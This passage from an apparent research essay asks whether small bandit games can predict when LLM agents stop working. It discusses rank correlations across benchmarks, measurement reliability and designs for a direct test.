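The *UltraHorizon* results allow a rough check on persistence itself. The table gives the average number of tool calls each model made when it could decide when to finish.

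| Model | Hidden rules of a grid | Letter sequences | Alien genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 91.2 | 17.8 | 132.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.1 | 17.9 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 109.6 | 21.9 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2 | 22.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 138.1 | 24.8 | 16.7 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

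$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.5 between the grid and the sequences, −0.6 between the grid and genetics, and −0.7 between the sequences and genetics. With only five models, these values could all be due to chance, and the counts include note-taking calls. Still, they provide no evidence that some models work longer than others across tasks.

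Gemini 3.1 Pro's persistence differed even more clearly between tasks. On AutoLab it typically stopped after 21% of its time and was one of the two earliest models to quit. In the repair experiment, it made 56 more calls after the evidence was sufficient. The harnesses differed, and the settings may have too, but a single persistence score could hardly have predicted both results.

Agents may tend to stop when they have something to submit. That would fit the AutoLab runs, which usually ended after a submission, and the blocked repairs, where the agent often had nothing finished to submit. If this is right, a bandit task leaves out the event that most often prompts an agent to stop.

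Llama 3.1 8B looks more consistent. It often kept playing the slot machine after being told in the prompt that stopping was best, almost never quit the risky tool tasks, and rarely acted on its own estimates in the search experiment. But a small model that is bad at following instructions might do all three, so this doesn't show a stable tendency to persist.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers have compared models' success on games with their success on other benchmarks, but not their stopping decisions. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports positive correlations across eight models, which were especially strong between the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and tests of mathematics and coding. *CausalGame* (2026) found correlations mostly below 0.35 between its games and other benchmarks, compared with 0.65 between its own two versions.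 In *APTBench* (2025), general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding mostly had weak or negative correlations with agent benchmarks, so a plausible resemblance between two tests is not enough to show that one predicts the other.

The first requirement is more models. In the repair experiment, the rank correlation between ordinary repair skill and calls after sufficient evidence was −0.38. With eight models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 20 models the threshold drops to about ±0.45. Models from one family tend to behave alike, so 20 versions from three families would be much weaker evidence than 20 unrelated models.

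Noise in the scores also hides real relationships. If the two tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, meaning the share of the variation in each score that reflects lasting differences between models, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

A true correlation of 0.7 between the two tests would appear as 0.44 if their reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5. Even a study of 20 models would have only about a 50% chance of showing it clearly. Each model therefore needs enough runs on both tests to make its scores reliable.

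The agent score must also distinguish stopping too late from stopping too early. The number of calls an agent makes after it has enough evidence can measure the first, and the points gained by similar runs that continued can measure the second. If the score used only average run length, a model that makes both mistakes could seem to stop at the right time, because its long and short runs can offset each other.

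The next step is to fit the relationship between game behavior and stopping on some agent tasks, then use it to predict stopping on tasks and model families left out of the fit. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) similarly predicts success on coding tasks, with separate estimates for the model and the software around it. *PACE* (2026) tests whether cheap questions can stand in for expensive agent benchmarks. Either approach could be adapted to predict stopping.

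Bandit results would also have to predict persistence better than simpler measures, such as the model's general ability or its behaviour in ten short agent runs. If those ten runs are better predictors of its behaviour in other runs, there is little reason to use a bandit for forecasting, even if bandit results do correlate with agent behaviour.

A more demanding test would compare changes within each model. Adding the handover tool and its instructions cut Kimi K2.5's calls after sufficient evidence by 45 and Qwen3-Coder 30B's by less than one. An experimenter could give models similar permission in a bandit task and see whether those whose stopping changes most there also change most in software repair. A match would be better evidence of a shared cause than similar rankings on the two tasks.

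### How much to expect from small games

The best argument for small games is that they have a known right answer, whereas agent researchers have to construct one. Chen and colleagues wrote rules for when the evidence was sufficient, Yang and colleagues used hidden tests afterwards, and *Long-Horizon Scaling* relied on similar runs that happened to continue. These methods are sensible, but none gives the exact value of one more step, which recursion can calculate for a small game.

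Small games also make causes easier to isolate, as *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) points out for exploration. An experimenter can change the payment for stopping, the horizon or the entry fee without changing anything else. In a coding task, changing the cost of continuing may also change the tools, the instructions and the chance of success.

The argument against using small games to predict persistence is that real stopping mistakes often come from difficulties that the games leave out. The patient-advocacy agents stopped because they couldn't find the route, and the coding agent kept checking a patch because it couldn't confirm that the patch worked. A bandit task that reports every payoff and lists "stop" beside the arms removes much of that difficulty.

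Failures in a small game are more informative than successes. If a model continues at a known loss even after the usual controls, it has a problem that could plausibly appear elsewhere. Perfect stopping shows only that the model can stop when the payoffs are visible and nobody is pressing it to finish.

A controlled agent task seems likely to predict persistence in working agents better than a bandit does. In the search experiment, for example, the researchers decided when the tool failed and whether it recovered, but the model still had to read text, judge it and decide what to do. They could also vary the budget, replay the same history and measure how well the model did if it answered immediately. Such a task keeps much of the control of a small game while testing more of what a working agent has to do.
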